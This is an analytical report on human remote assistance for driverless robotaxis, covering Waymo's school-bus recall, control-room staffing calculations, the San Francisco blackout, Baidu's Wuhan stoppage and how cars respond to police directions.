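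A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software because its cars were passing school buses for another reason. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, some cars that had stopped or slowed for a school bus wrongly calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and its Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall.

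The car on East Oltorf Street presumably had this fix. It stayed stopped for the bus, as intended, until a remote assistant told it there was nothing to wait for. A software update can't prevent an assistant from making a mistake, but it can change which questions the car sends and what it does with the answers.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. If wrong answers from assistants caused some of them, the cars could have passed buses even though the software fix worked as designed.

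Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras.

Waymo also says its cars are better than human drivers around school buses. They encounter school buses thousands of times a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, and the company notes that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is much worse than human drivers', perhaps by a factor of ten. Settling this would require counting how often each group meets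 a stopped school bus in the same city.

### Why a remote person can misread a scene

At the school bus, situation awareness means seeing the red lights and stop arms, knowing that traffic has to stop, and expecting a child to cross. Someone who misses the lights and stop arms is also likely to miss that traffic has to stop and that a child may cross.

A driver builds this awareness continuously. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (2021) that a remote operator has to start from nothing, because they "drop in" to a scene without having seen what led up to it. Someone sitting in the Waymo could have watched the bus slow down and the children gather at the kerb, but the assistant received the question after the bus had already stopped.

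The images also contain less information than the real scene. Video from a forward camera gives weaker depth cues, and any sound is of poorer quality and harder to hear over the noise of the control room. But the car's sensors can detect things that a driver would miss.

Building up awareness of a traffic scene takes time. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the vehicles. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge the vehicles' relative speeds. Waymo's assistants answer within seconds on average. Such quick answers can still be careful, because checking whether a bus's lights are flashing is a much smaller task than reproducing a traffic layout. Interpreting the fallen cones is closer to reproducing a layout, since the assistant has to relate the cones,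 the arrow board, the permanent sign and the lanes to one another.

Remote operators can understand a situation much faster when the vehicle identifies the problem. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles that Mutzenich and colleagues describe, operators took about 29 seconds when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, and 162 seconds when it couldn't specify the problem.

But a specific question can also obscure important information. The one in Austin combined two questions, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Software that receives only "No" can't distinguish between these meanings, although the first would be doubtful if the software had clearly detected a school bus. A yes-or-no question also gives the assistant no obvious way to report that the lights are hard to see or that children are waiting at the kerb.

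Assistants may also trust the software too much. If the software had missed the stop arms, the 3D view on the assistant's screen might show an ordinary bus, which would seem to confirm the wrong answer. An assistant who is often asked about buses whose signals are off may also come to expect this and get used to answering "No".

Some companies also judge assistants partly on speed. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it measures their performance by "correctness and handling time", and Motional considers how long they take to connect and resolve a request. A quick response can improve safety when a car is blocking a lane, but there was little reason to hurry at a stopped school bus.

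### What people see in driving videos

Few experiments have tested how well people understand a road scene from video alone. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), ten British drivers watched eight silent videos filmed from a car on motorways, main roads, country lanes and residential streets. When each video stopped, they described what was happening and predicted what would happen next.

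Two of the ten reported something that had not happened. One described a second roundabout, and the other said a car had flashed its lights. A third said they had indicated before going round a vehicle, although the video could not have shown this. The researchers attribute this last error to expectation, since drivers are supposed to indicate in that situation.

Such errors were rare among 160 spoken answers, and the experiment was designed to catalogue what people notice, not to measure their accuracy. The participants were not trained assistants, and no car was waiting for an answer. The result is still relevant to the night scene, where an assistant who expects a complete row of cones could mentally fill in the gap or assume that a permanent sign still applies. The Austin mistake may have been different, because the assistant seems to have missed something that was there.

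Sound may help remote assistants. In a preliminary test, the researchers found that road noise probably gave viewers extra cues, for example about speed, and they removed it because some participants might not have had their sound on. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) recommends asking remote drivers about what a driver would normally feel through the body, such as the slope of the road and the car's speed. These cues matter more for remote driving than for deciding which lane is closed.

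A common way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation, ask participants about the scene and compare their answers with what was there. Linkov and Vanžura consider such interruptions unsuitable on public roads, where they prefer eye tracking and ratings by observers. A company could use the method safely by freezing recordings of past requests, to test whether its assistants notice a stop arm without being told to look for it.

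Better displays have helped with other parts of the job, such as choosing a path in the roadworks experiment by Colley and colleagues, but this does not show that they would help someone read a signal correctly.

### Whether the car rejects bad advice

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would not act on dangerous advice, but his office says the Austin case casts doubt on this. The office asks whether the assistant had a US driver's licence, whether a slow connection had made the images out of date, and why the car followed the advice.

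Waymo says its system is designed to refuse path suggestions that are unsafe in real-time conditions, and that it tests this with every software release. In Austin, though, the lane past the bus was probably clear, so a check for obstacles would not have caught the remote assistant's mistake. The car needed to stay stopped because of the bus's signals, and it had requested help because its software could not interpret them with confidence.

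The car could still have braked if a child had stepped out, but braking for people in the road is not a good substitute for staying stopped. Waymo notes in its recall filing that the sensors for detecting people kept working while its cars passed school buses. That reduces the danger, but a bus can hide a child until the child is almost in the lane. In another Austin incident, reported by The Straits Times, a driverless car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

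Whatever had made the car stop and ask was some evidence against the assistant's answer. Suppose the car estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that assistants are right 99% of the time. A single "No" should lower the estimate to about 8%, which is still far too high for the car to drive past a school bus. The table shows how different answers would change the estimate. The numbers are illustrative.

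| Answer the car receives | Chance that the signals are active |
|---|---|
| None yet | 90% |
| "No" from an assistant who is unsure, and right 90% of the time in such cases | 50% |
| "No" from an assistant who is right 99% of the time | 8% |
| "No" from an assistant who is certain, and right 99.9% of the time in such cases | 0.9% |
| "No" from two assistants, each right 99% of the time, if a fifth of their mistakes are shared | 2% |
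| "No" from two assistants, each right 99% of the time, if their mistakes are independent | 0.09% |

If the car used the same 0.1% threshold as at the cones, it should drive on only in the case shown in the last row. Waymo has not published the car's estimate or how its software combines that estimate with an assistant's answer. The car may have estimated a much lower risk than this example assumes. But if the software treats the assistant's answer as fact and discards its own estimate, it loses the only evidence that could reveal the mistake.

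The companies' assurance is therefore probably true of many physical dangers but much weaker for questions of meaning, such as whether a signal applies or a lane is open, which are also the questions a car most needs a person to answer.

### Second opinions and better questions

As the table shows, a second opinion is worth much less if both assistants tend to make the same mistakes. The second assistant should therefore not see the first one's answer, and should get different evidence if possible, such as another camera's view or video from a few seconds earlier.

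Confidence ratings cost less because they need only one person. They are useful only if assistants who say they are certain are right more often than those who express doubt. A company could check this with recorded scenes where it knows the correct answer. It would also have to avoid penalising assistants for admitting doubt, or they might learn to click "certain" every time.

The most promising change may be to ask assistants what they see instead of what they conclude. The car in Austin could have sent separate questions about whether the vehicle was a school bus, whether a stop arm was out, and whether red lights were flashing. Each question could allow the answer "can't tell" and come with an enlarged video clip, because a flashing light may be dark in a single image. If the assistant confirmed the school bus but couldn't see the lights, the car would stay stopped. At the cones, the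 assistant could mark which way the arrow board points and which cones belong to the row before naming the open lane.

These steps would add several seconds to each answer. The delay hardly matters at a school bus, because the bus will usually leave soon and settle the question. The car can accept "Yes" immediately and keep waiting after "No" until it has more evidence. At roadworks, waiting doesn't settle anything, and a car blocking a freeway lane doesn't have time for many questions. Careful questioning is therefore easiest for a car stopped in a safe place.

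### What companies disclose about mistakes

Senator Markey also asked each company to describe any crash or near-miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. May Mobility and Waymo treated the details as confidential. Waymo's letter is dated 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident, and does not mention it.

Zoox answered that its crash reports to NHTSA would show whether an assistant had been involved. Those reports would not have included the Austin case, because nobody crashed. Cameras on the bus recorded the cars that passed it, and a federal investigation revealed the assistant's answer. If an assistant sends a car into an empty closed lane at night, the mistake may not be filmed or investigated.

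The companies keep their own records. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, and team leads review a sample. May Mobility records its assistants' screens, turns poorly handled sessions into training simulations and counsels the person involved. It dismisses assistants if a problem is severe or persists. Interiano says Aurora investigates how an error occurred and may change its tools or processes as a result.

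Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires further training before the assistant returns to live work. This protects passengers from someone who has misunderstood a rule, but it could also discourage assistants from reporting mistakes that nobody else has noticed. If a badly worded question caused the mistake, other assistants could still make it after one is retrained.

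### Shifts, breaks and drug tests

Even a well-designed question needs someone alert to answer it. The companies' letters describe very different working conditions.

| Company | Shifts and breaks | Checks for alcohol and drugs during employment |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week, with lunch and other breaks | Tests on reasonable suspicion |
| May Mobility | Just under 7 hours of active work, with 10 minutes' break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch | Questionnaire and manager's assessment before every shift |
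| Motional | No hours given | Removal from duty, and possibly a test, after signs of impairment |
| Nuro | No hours given | Regular drug tests |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and lunch, for at most five days in a row | Random tests, and tests on suspicion or after an accident |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including nights | Random tests of 45% of assistants every three months, and tests on suspicion |
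| Zoox | Regular breaks, but no hours given | Ban on working under the influence |

If Waymo chooses people independently each time, about 9% of its assistants would go a whole year without a random test. The programme is still a strong deterrent compared with testing only on suspicion, because a manager is unlikely to notice mild impairment, especially in someone who spends the shift looking at a screen.

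Fatigue is harder to test for. May Mobility asks its assistants before each shift whether they are well rested, and Aurora lets staff report fatigue without fear of punishment. Both measures depend on tired people recognising that they are tired. Waymo's assistants can log out for a break at any time, and the system gives their requests to someone else.

Aurora's 12-hour shifts look the most demanding, although its staff get three or four days off each week. Long shifts and night work generally make people more tired, but none of the companies has published error rates by hour of the shift, so it is impossible to tell whether May Mobility's frequent breaks lead to better answers. Workload also matters, since an assistant who waits an hour for a request may be less alert than one who answers them steadily.

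The assistant in Michigan made the Austin mistake at 8:55 am local time, so there is little reason to blame night-shift fatigue. However, the NTSB has not reported how long the assistant had been working.

Training also varies. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility's assistants train in simulations, then with real vehicles on private roads, and later on public roads under supervision. Waymo screens applicants for colour blindness, which is relevant to reading red lights, and its training includes playback of real events. The assistant in Austin would have had to pass Waymo's test for that type of request, so an assistant who passes can evidently still make a basic mistake.

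### Waymo's staff in the Philippines

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, and about half of its assistants work in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that, of the seven companies, only Waymo has remote assistants overseas and only Waymo has a substantial share without a US driver's licence. The Office argues that a foreign licence can't replace a US one because the rules of the road differ. Motional also allows some assistants to work without a licence, but only a few people who can't get one because of a physical disability.

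Waymo replies that its assistants in the Philippines never drive the cars. They must have a valid driving licence recognised there, a clean driving record and good English, and pass drug tests. Waymo trains them in local US road rules and retrains all its assistants every six months. Only a specialist team in the United States handles the most complex work, such as responding to collisions.

The assistant who made the mistake about the school bus in Austin worked in Michigan, and the car's question was about what the assistant could see, not what the law required. Five human drivers passed the same bus, most or all of them presumably with US licences. The senator's concern is still reasonable, because drivers in many countries don't have to stop for a bus on the other side of the road, and someone who learned to drive there may not understand why its lights matter.

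Assistants in the Philippines may even have an advantage at roadworks. Crews often close lanes at night, and 2 am in Phoenix is 5 pm in the Philippines, so an assistant there could answer a question about traffic cones in the afternoon, while a colleague in Arizona would be in the middle of a night shift.

A driving licence is weak evidence that someone can interpret a confusing scene on a screen, because it shows only that they once passed a general driving test. Waymo could test this by showing both groups the same recorded scenes, including school buses and night-time lane closures, and publishing how often each group was wrong.

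## How many remote assistants a fleet needs

Second opinions and more careful questions can prevent some mistakes by remote assistants, but they take more of the assistants' time. If too few people are on duty, a car at the fallen cones may wait several minutes for an answer, perhaps in the only open lane. Call centres have dealt with the same staffing problem for about a century, and robotaxi companies can borrow their methods.

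### From requests to waiting times

The calculation starts with the load, which is the average number of assistants who would be busy if no request ever had to wait:

load = request rate × handling time.

If a fleet sends 25 requests a minute and an assistant needs one minute for each, the load is 25. If a second assistant checks every answer and also takes a minute, the load rises to 50.

A company needs more assistants than this, because requests arrive at irregular intervals. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies a call-centre formula called Erlang C to remote operators. It gives the chance P that a new request has to wait:

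P = W ÷ (S + W)

S = the sum of Aⁱ ÷ i! for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1

W = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A)

N is the number of assistants on duty, and A is the load. The letter i stands for a possible number of requests in progress, and i! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to i (0! counts as 1). S is proportional to the chance that at least one assistant is free, and W to the chance that all of them are busy. Requests that have to wait do so for an average of

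handling time ÷ (N − A).

The table applies both formulas to an invented fleet with 70 assistants and requests that take one minute on average.

| Requests per minute | Share of assistants busy | Chance of having to wait | Average wait for those that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36% | Less than one in a trillion | 1 second |
| 50 | 71% | 0.5% | 3 seconds |
| 60 | 86% | 15% | 6 seconds |
| 65 | 93% | 44% | 12 seconds |
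| 69 | 99% | 86% | 1 minute |
| 75 | 100% | Nearly certain | Keeps growing |

The assistants can answer 70 requests a minute, so the team has ample slack at 25. At 75, the formulas no longer apply, because the queue grows by 5 a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and a new request has to wait about 4 minutes (275 ÷ 70). Waits therefore stay short over a wide range of request rates and then get much longer within a narrow one, so a team that has coped easily for months may be close to its limit without any obvious sign.

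Requests wait less often and for less time with a large team than with a small one. Seven assistants with 6 requests a minute are exactly as busy as 70 assistants with 60, but 61% of the smaller team's requests have to wait, for an average of a minute, compared with 15% of the larger team's, for an average of six seconds. This favours a single worldwide team. Waymo gives up some of the advantage by sending each request only to assistants certified for that type, although the certification may well be worth the longer waits.

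### When one car's request makes another more likely

If requests for help are independent, as Erlang C assumes, a few remote staff can support a very large fleet. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) simulated a day's traffic at 1,097 freeway merge points in three California counties, using road-sensor data from a Wednesday in August 2018. A remote supervisor had to watch a merge whenever the automated car could reach another vehicle. The fleet needed over 99% fewer supervisors than with one in every car, and combining the counties' teams reduced the number further. But the simulation covered one ordinary weekday, and the paper leaves construction zones and days with unusual traffic to future work.

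In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied requests that arrive in batches. In their main example, a car that needs help simulates several possible futures and sends each one to a different person, so one car creates many tasks at once. They set the staffing level so that the tasks would exceed the team's capacity only 0.1% of the time. Drivers in Los Angeles cover about 2.1 times as many miles as drivers in Minneapolis, but the calculated staff for Los Angeles was only about 1.8 times as large. Doubling the batch size exactly doubled the staff. The mathematics is much the same when a batch consists of requests from many cars about the same event.

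Goodall considers an extreme case in which automated vehicles do all the driving in the United States and each needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. About 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could support them. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment, and if an emergency stopped all of them at once, the country would have far too few operators to help them.

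### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its cars in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the answer before proceeding. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of the cars drove in the affected area at some point.

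For the first few hours, Waymo noticed no significant problem at dark traffic signals. Around 3 pm it began to recall cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at junctions with dark signals and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and worked faster to park the cars or bring them back.

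Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). But Waymo also recorded 1,593 stoppages, which the Commission defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car "cannot proceed" without outside help, for example from remote assistance. The car drove on by itself in over 96% of these stoppages, and people had to retrieve it in the rest.

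Waymo warns that the total does not measure its effect on traffic. The total may include cars that were waiting behind another vehicle or at a congested merge, and Waymo says it cannot always tell whether a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop. These objections are fair, but the total also leaves out waits of less than two minutes and counts a three-minute stop the same as a 40-minute one. The 96% may include cars that drove on only after an assistant finally answered, so it is not the share that managed without help.

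*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides prevents new trips, but cars already on the street still have to find parking or drive back through dark junctions. One city transit vehicle was stuck behind a stopped Waymo for 41 minutes.

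The blackout also overloaded the team that answers Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

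Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The timeline mostly supports this view. Waymo had known about dark signals since noon and kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the surge began. The software still contributed, because its design made hundreds of cars depend on the same team for the same confirmation.

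Waymo says its cars usually resolve their own requests before an assistant answers, which keeps the queue short, much as it does when callers hang up because they no longer need help. During the blackout, cars at dark signals waited for an answer instead, and the traffic they held up may have led to further requests. Waymo has not published how many assistants were on duty or how long the waits were, so the invented fleet above illustrates the mechanism but does not reconstruct the evening.

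### Fewer requests or more people

Hiring enough assistants for such a surge would be very expensive. If 829 cars each sent a one-minute request at the same moment, 70 assistants would need about 12 minutes to answer them all. Answering them within two minutes would take about 415 assistants, nearly all of whom would be idle on an ordinary day.

Waymo's fixes instead aim to detect a surge earlier and reduce the number of requests. Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. In the invented example, a company that noticed the surge after 10 minutes would have 50 cars waiting rather than 275, and a new request would wait about 43 seconds. Waymo can also mark a whole region as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. If this cut the rate from 75 a minute to 25, the queue of 275 would clear in about 6 minutes.

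When a person marks a region, that one decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. The same approach could work at the fallen cones, where assistants would otherwise answer the same question for every car that arrives before morning. Once an assistant has established that the right lane is closed, the company could send that answer to the whole fleet. The answer would need an expiry time, because crews move cones, and more than one person should check it, because a mistake would affect every car.

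These fixes suit power failures best. An earthquake could damage roads, signals and mobile networks at once. Cars would then send several kinds of requests, which an alert for dark signals might not detect. SFMTA wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test them with city agencies. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operators.

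Waymo says in its filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the Commission needs to address in its current rulemaking. It also opposes a required response time for passenger support, because staffing needs change as a fleet grows and the cars improve. Those changes would quickly make a fixed number of assistants per car outdated, but a limit on how long a car may block a road while it waits for help could stay the same, since a company could meet it with more staff, better software or fewer cars.

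### Wuhan, where the cars lost their connection

Even a very large team of remote assistants can't help cars that can't reach it. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped on roads in Wuhan, Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Baidu had more than 1,000 such cars in the city. Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and later blamed a "system failure".

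The Chinese technology news report *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026) puts the number at 80 to 100 and traces the stoppage to lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. Losing contact triggered a minimal risk strategy that stopped the cars where they were, including on major ring roads. Several drivers behind them could not stop in time and hit them. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, and neither the SOS button nor the phone in the car brought effective help.

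If this explanation is correct, Baidu's cars had in effect no team to help them, which makes N zero in the formula, whereas Waymo's cars in San Francisco reached a team that was too busy. The remedy is a car that can get itself to a safer place without a connection. A draft Chinese national standard, completed in June 2026, would require the ADS to handle the situation with its own onboard system if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

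The stoppage affected more than Baidu. China stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. Authorisations had resumed by late July, as San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, but Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was still suspended 100 days after the stoppage.

### What 43 cars per assistant means

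In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty, or about 43 cars per assistant. According to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), the Chinese company WeRide reported 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, but only three per operator in Saudi Arabia. The article gives a ratio of 20 for Pony.ai, another Chinese company. The companies work in different cities and may define an operator differently, so the ratios are not a reliable way to rank their software.

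Waymo's fleet has grown since February 2026. Its closed-lane recall, filed on 19 November 2026, covered 4,488 vehicles. Keeping the same ratio of assistants to cars would take about 105 assistants. If Waymo still had 70 on duty, each would cover about 64 cars.

Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats the ratio of assistants to cars as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without human input. A rough calculation from Waymo's mileage gives strong evidence that people are not secretly driving the cars. The cars drove over four million miles a week, and 70 assistants working around the clock provide about 42 million seconds a week, which is at most 10.6 seconds per mile. At an average of 15 mph, a mile takes four minutes, so assistants could be helping for no more than about 4% of the driving time.

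The number of cars per remote assistant is weak evidence of how often the cars need help. If each request takes 30 seconds, the same 70 assistants could be constantly busy with a request every 3 miles, or idle 99% of the time with one every 300 miles. The ratio also depends on how much spare capacity a company wants and how long its assistants take per request. A company could raise the ratio immediately by sending assistants home and letting cars wait longer.

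### The dispute over how often cars ask

Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their remote assistants help, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Tesla said the information would reveal trade secrets, Futurism reports. Waymo keeps detailed records but told the senator that the number of requests per mile was "not material", according to TechYes.

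Cummings believes companies don't disclose how often remote assistants are involved because the figures would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are", as quoted in Futurism. She argues that people would then see how far away truly autonomous vehicles are. Waymo replies that requests per mile are falling and that many requests need no answer.

Staffing estimates based on disengagements, the occasions when a test car leaves automated mode, may be far too low. Daw and colleagues based their estimates for city taxis on Cruise's 2018 rate of one disengagement every 5,205 miles, and Goodall's estimate also relies on disengagement reports. But Cruise's cars in San Francisco triggered one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average, according to Hickert and colleagues, which is 1,000 to 2,000 times as often. The two rates come from different years and count different things, since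 a remote assistant can help a car without the car leaving automated mode.

Waymo's point about unneeded requests has some merit, since cars with a low threshold for requesting help make many of them. A low request rate can also be a bad sign, because a car that fails to recognise a closed lane does not request help. Cummings is right that the public needs the figures, but the number of requests alone would not show how much the cars depend on assistants. Companies would also need to publish how often an assistant's answer changed what the car did.

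Staffing depends on the total number of requests, which can rise despite the decline in requests per mile. If requests per mile fell by 30% while the fleet's mileage doubled, assistants would have 40% more requests to answer. Even the total would not have predicted the demand during the blackout, so companies should also report their busiest hours and longest waits. Waymo voluntarily released the number of stoppages for 20 December, but San Francisco told the Commission in February that it could not see where each one happened or how long it lasted, because Waymo treats its detailed reports as confidential.

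## Directions from police, road workers and passengers

A remote assistant has to work out from video which lane is open, but a road worker standing at the fallen cones already knows and can wave the car to the left. Most human drivers would follow that wave without much thought. The automated driving system (ADS) has to recognise the wave as an instruction, decide whether the person has the authority to give it, and keep obeying it if a passing lorry hides the person.

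Robotaxis have had trouble with this outside roadworks too. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In the letter, NHTSA rejects the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

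### Reading a wave or a patrol car

The software typically reads a hand signal by finding the person in the camera images, tracking the arms from frame to frame, and using a neural network to classify the movement as, for example, "stop" or "go". Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time and took about 0.625 seconds to do so. That is fast enough, since a car at 50 km/h travels less than 9 metres in that time. But if the errors were independent, a car that passed 20 officers would have a 46% chance of misreading at least one of them.

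That test also used controlled conditions and a standard set of gestures. Real officers improvise, and their arms may be hidden by smoke, rain or another vehicle. Some robotaxis already respond to police gestures, according to a TÜV SÜD review that Tandon and colleagues cite. But police officials from Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco told PERF, a US policing research group, that driverless cars do not always respond appropriately to officers directing traffic. Austin's first responders made the same complaint to their city council in spring 2026, especially about signals from police on motorcycles, as WIRED reported in *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*.

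Officers also give instructions with their vehicles. In a traffic break, or rolling road block, officers in one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic so a crew can clear debris or a crash. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he still slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

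On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo on northbound Interstate 280 in the San Francisco Bay Area tried to pass a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers were slowing traffic to clear debris. Several officers had to block the car with their vehicles, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. The car eventually stayed back with the other traffic. This was one of the incidents that led to California's order barring Waymo from freeways.

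A planner that treats a patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle will try to pass it, and a patrol car weaving between lanes repeatedly leaves gaps. Hogan doubts that the Waymo would have hit anything. The greater danger is to people ahead who step onto the road because they believe the police have closed it.

### An officer hidden behind traffic

The crash behind recall 26E087 apparently happened even though the car had recognised a police officer's signal to stop. On 8 May 2026, police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. According to AutoSpies' account of Waymo's filing in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

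Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a crash report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA that month. It probably describes the same event, although the published version omits the day. At 10:01 am in Austin, a Waymo with nobody at the wheel stopped where officers were directing traffic and moved off after the cross traffic cleared. A passenger car then entered the intersection at an officer's direction. The Waymo slowed to yield but was still travelling at 8 mph (13 km/h) when the two cars collided. Nobody reported an injury, and tow trucks removed both cars.

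Software that plans only from what it can currently detect will drop an instruction as soon as the person disappears. It needs to store the instruction and decide how long it remains valid. Suppose officers change their signal every 30 seconds on average, at unpredictable moments. The chance that "stop" still applies t seconds after the car loses sight of the officer is then

P(stop still applies) = e^(−t/30).

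After 5 seconds, P is 85%. If driving out against an officer's signal were as harmful as entering a closed lane, the car could apply the 0.1% threshold used for the cones, and P would take about three and a half minutes to fall below it. A short timer is therefore a poor way to end an instruction. The car should wait until it sees the officer give a new signal, and request remote assistance if the officer stays hidden.

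Surrounding traffic can help too. When an officer is directing an intersection, cross traffic is presumably moving because the officer has let it go, so the vehicles that hid the officer were also evidence that the Waymo should stay where it was.

The recall covers the same vehicles as the closed-lane recall. AutoSpies reports that Waymo began releasing the software update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and that the public filing came later partly because the company and NHTSA were discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. According to The Straits Times, Waymo completed the update on 6 November. The traffic break on Interstate 280 happened the same day, but the update concerned intersections. This suggests that teaching a car to obey an officer's hand signals does not automatically teach it to respond to how an officer is driving.

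Automated vehicles can also have difficulty telling when an instruction has ended. In 2022, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that had its headlights off at night. Tandon and colleagues note that the car moved forward briefly after the officer walked away, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. A human driver knows that a traffic stop continues while the officer is out of sight, but that an officer directing traffic may leave when the job is done.

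### The Austin shooting

On 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured at least 14 in downtown Austin. A Waymo picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* uses a bystander's video and the company's account to reconstruct what happened next.

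People shouted at the car to go. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and used a phone to scan a QR code on the car's side to reach Waymo's specialists. About 30 seconds later, the officer got into the front seat. With Waymo's staff on the line, the officer took nearly another minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance crew had already looked for another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences.

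The procedure worked roughly as designed, but an officer at a mass shooting had to spend time moving a taxi. Remote assistance could not replace the officer, because Waymo's assistants only advise and Axios described the car as caught between two conflicting tasks. A remote driver might have backed it out of the way, but only with a connection and a clear view of the crowded street. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called blocking an ambulance in such a situation "an unacceptable operational failure".

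The three minutes also depended on an officer being close by and on Waymo answering quickly. Austin officers told the council that they had previously waited up to three minutes just to reach a remote agent, and dispatchers waited far longer during the San Francisco blackout. A switch that worked without a call would be faster, but a thief could use it too. Giving responders a code that works when nobody answers would be a reasonable compromise, provided the companies agreed on one method. Police told PERF that procedures differ from company to company, which makes them hard to remember in an emergency.

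### Who should move a stuck car

Moving a car can take much longer than it did in Austin. In August 2025, a grass fire stopped traffic on Interstate 280 near Redwood City, and the highway patrol turned everyone around on the freeway. A remote worker told a 911 dispatcher that a Waymo there was "not able to turn around" and asked for officers to drive it away and arrange transport for its passenger, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. An officer spent about 30 minutes driving the car to a park-and-ride lot, according to a summary of the investigation by Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site.

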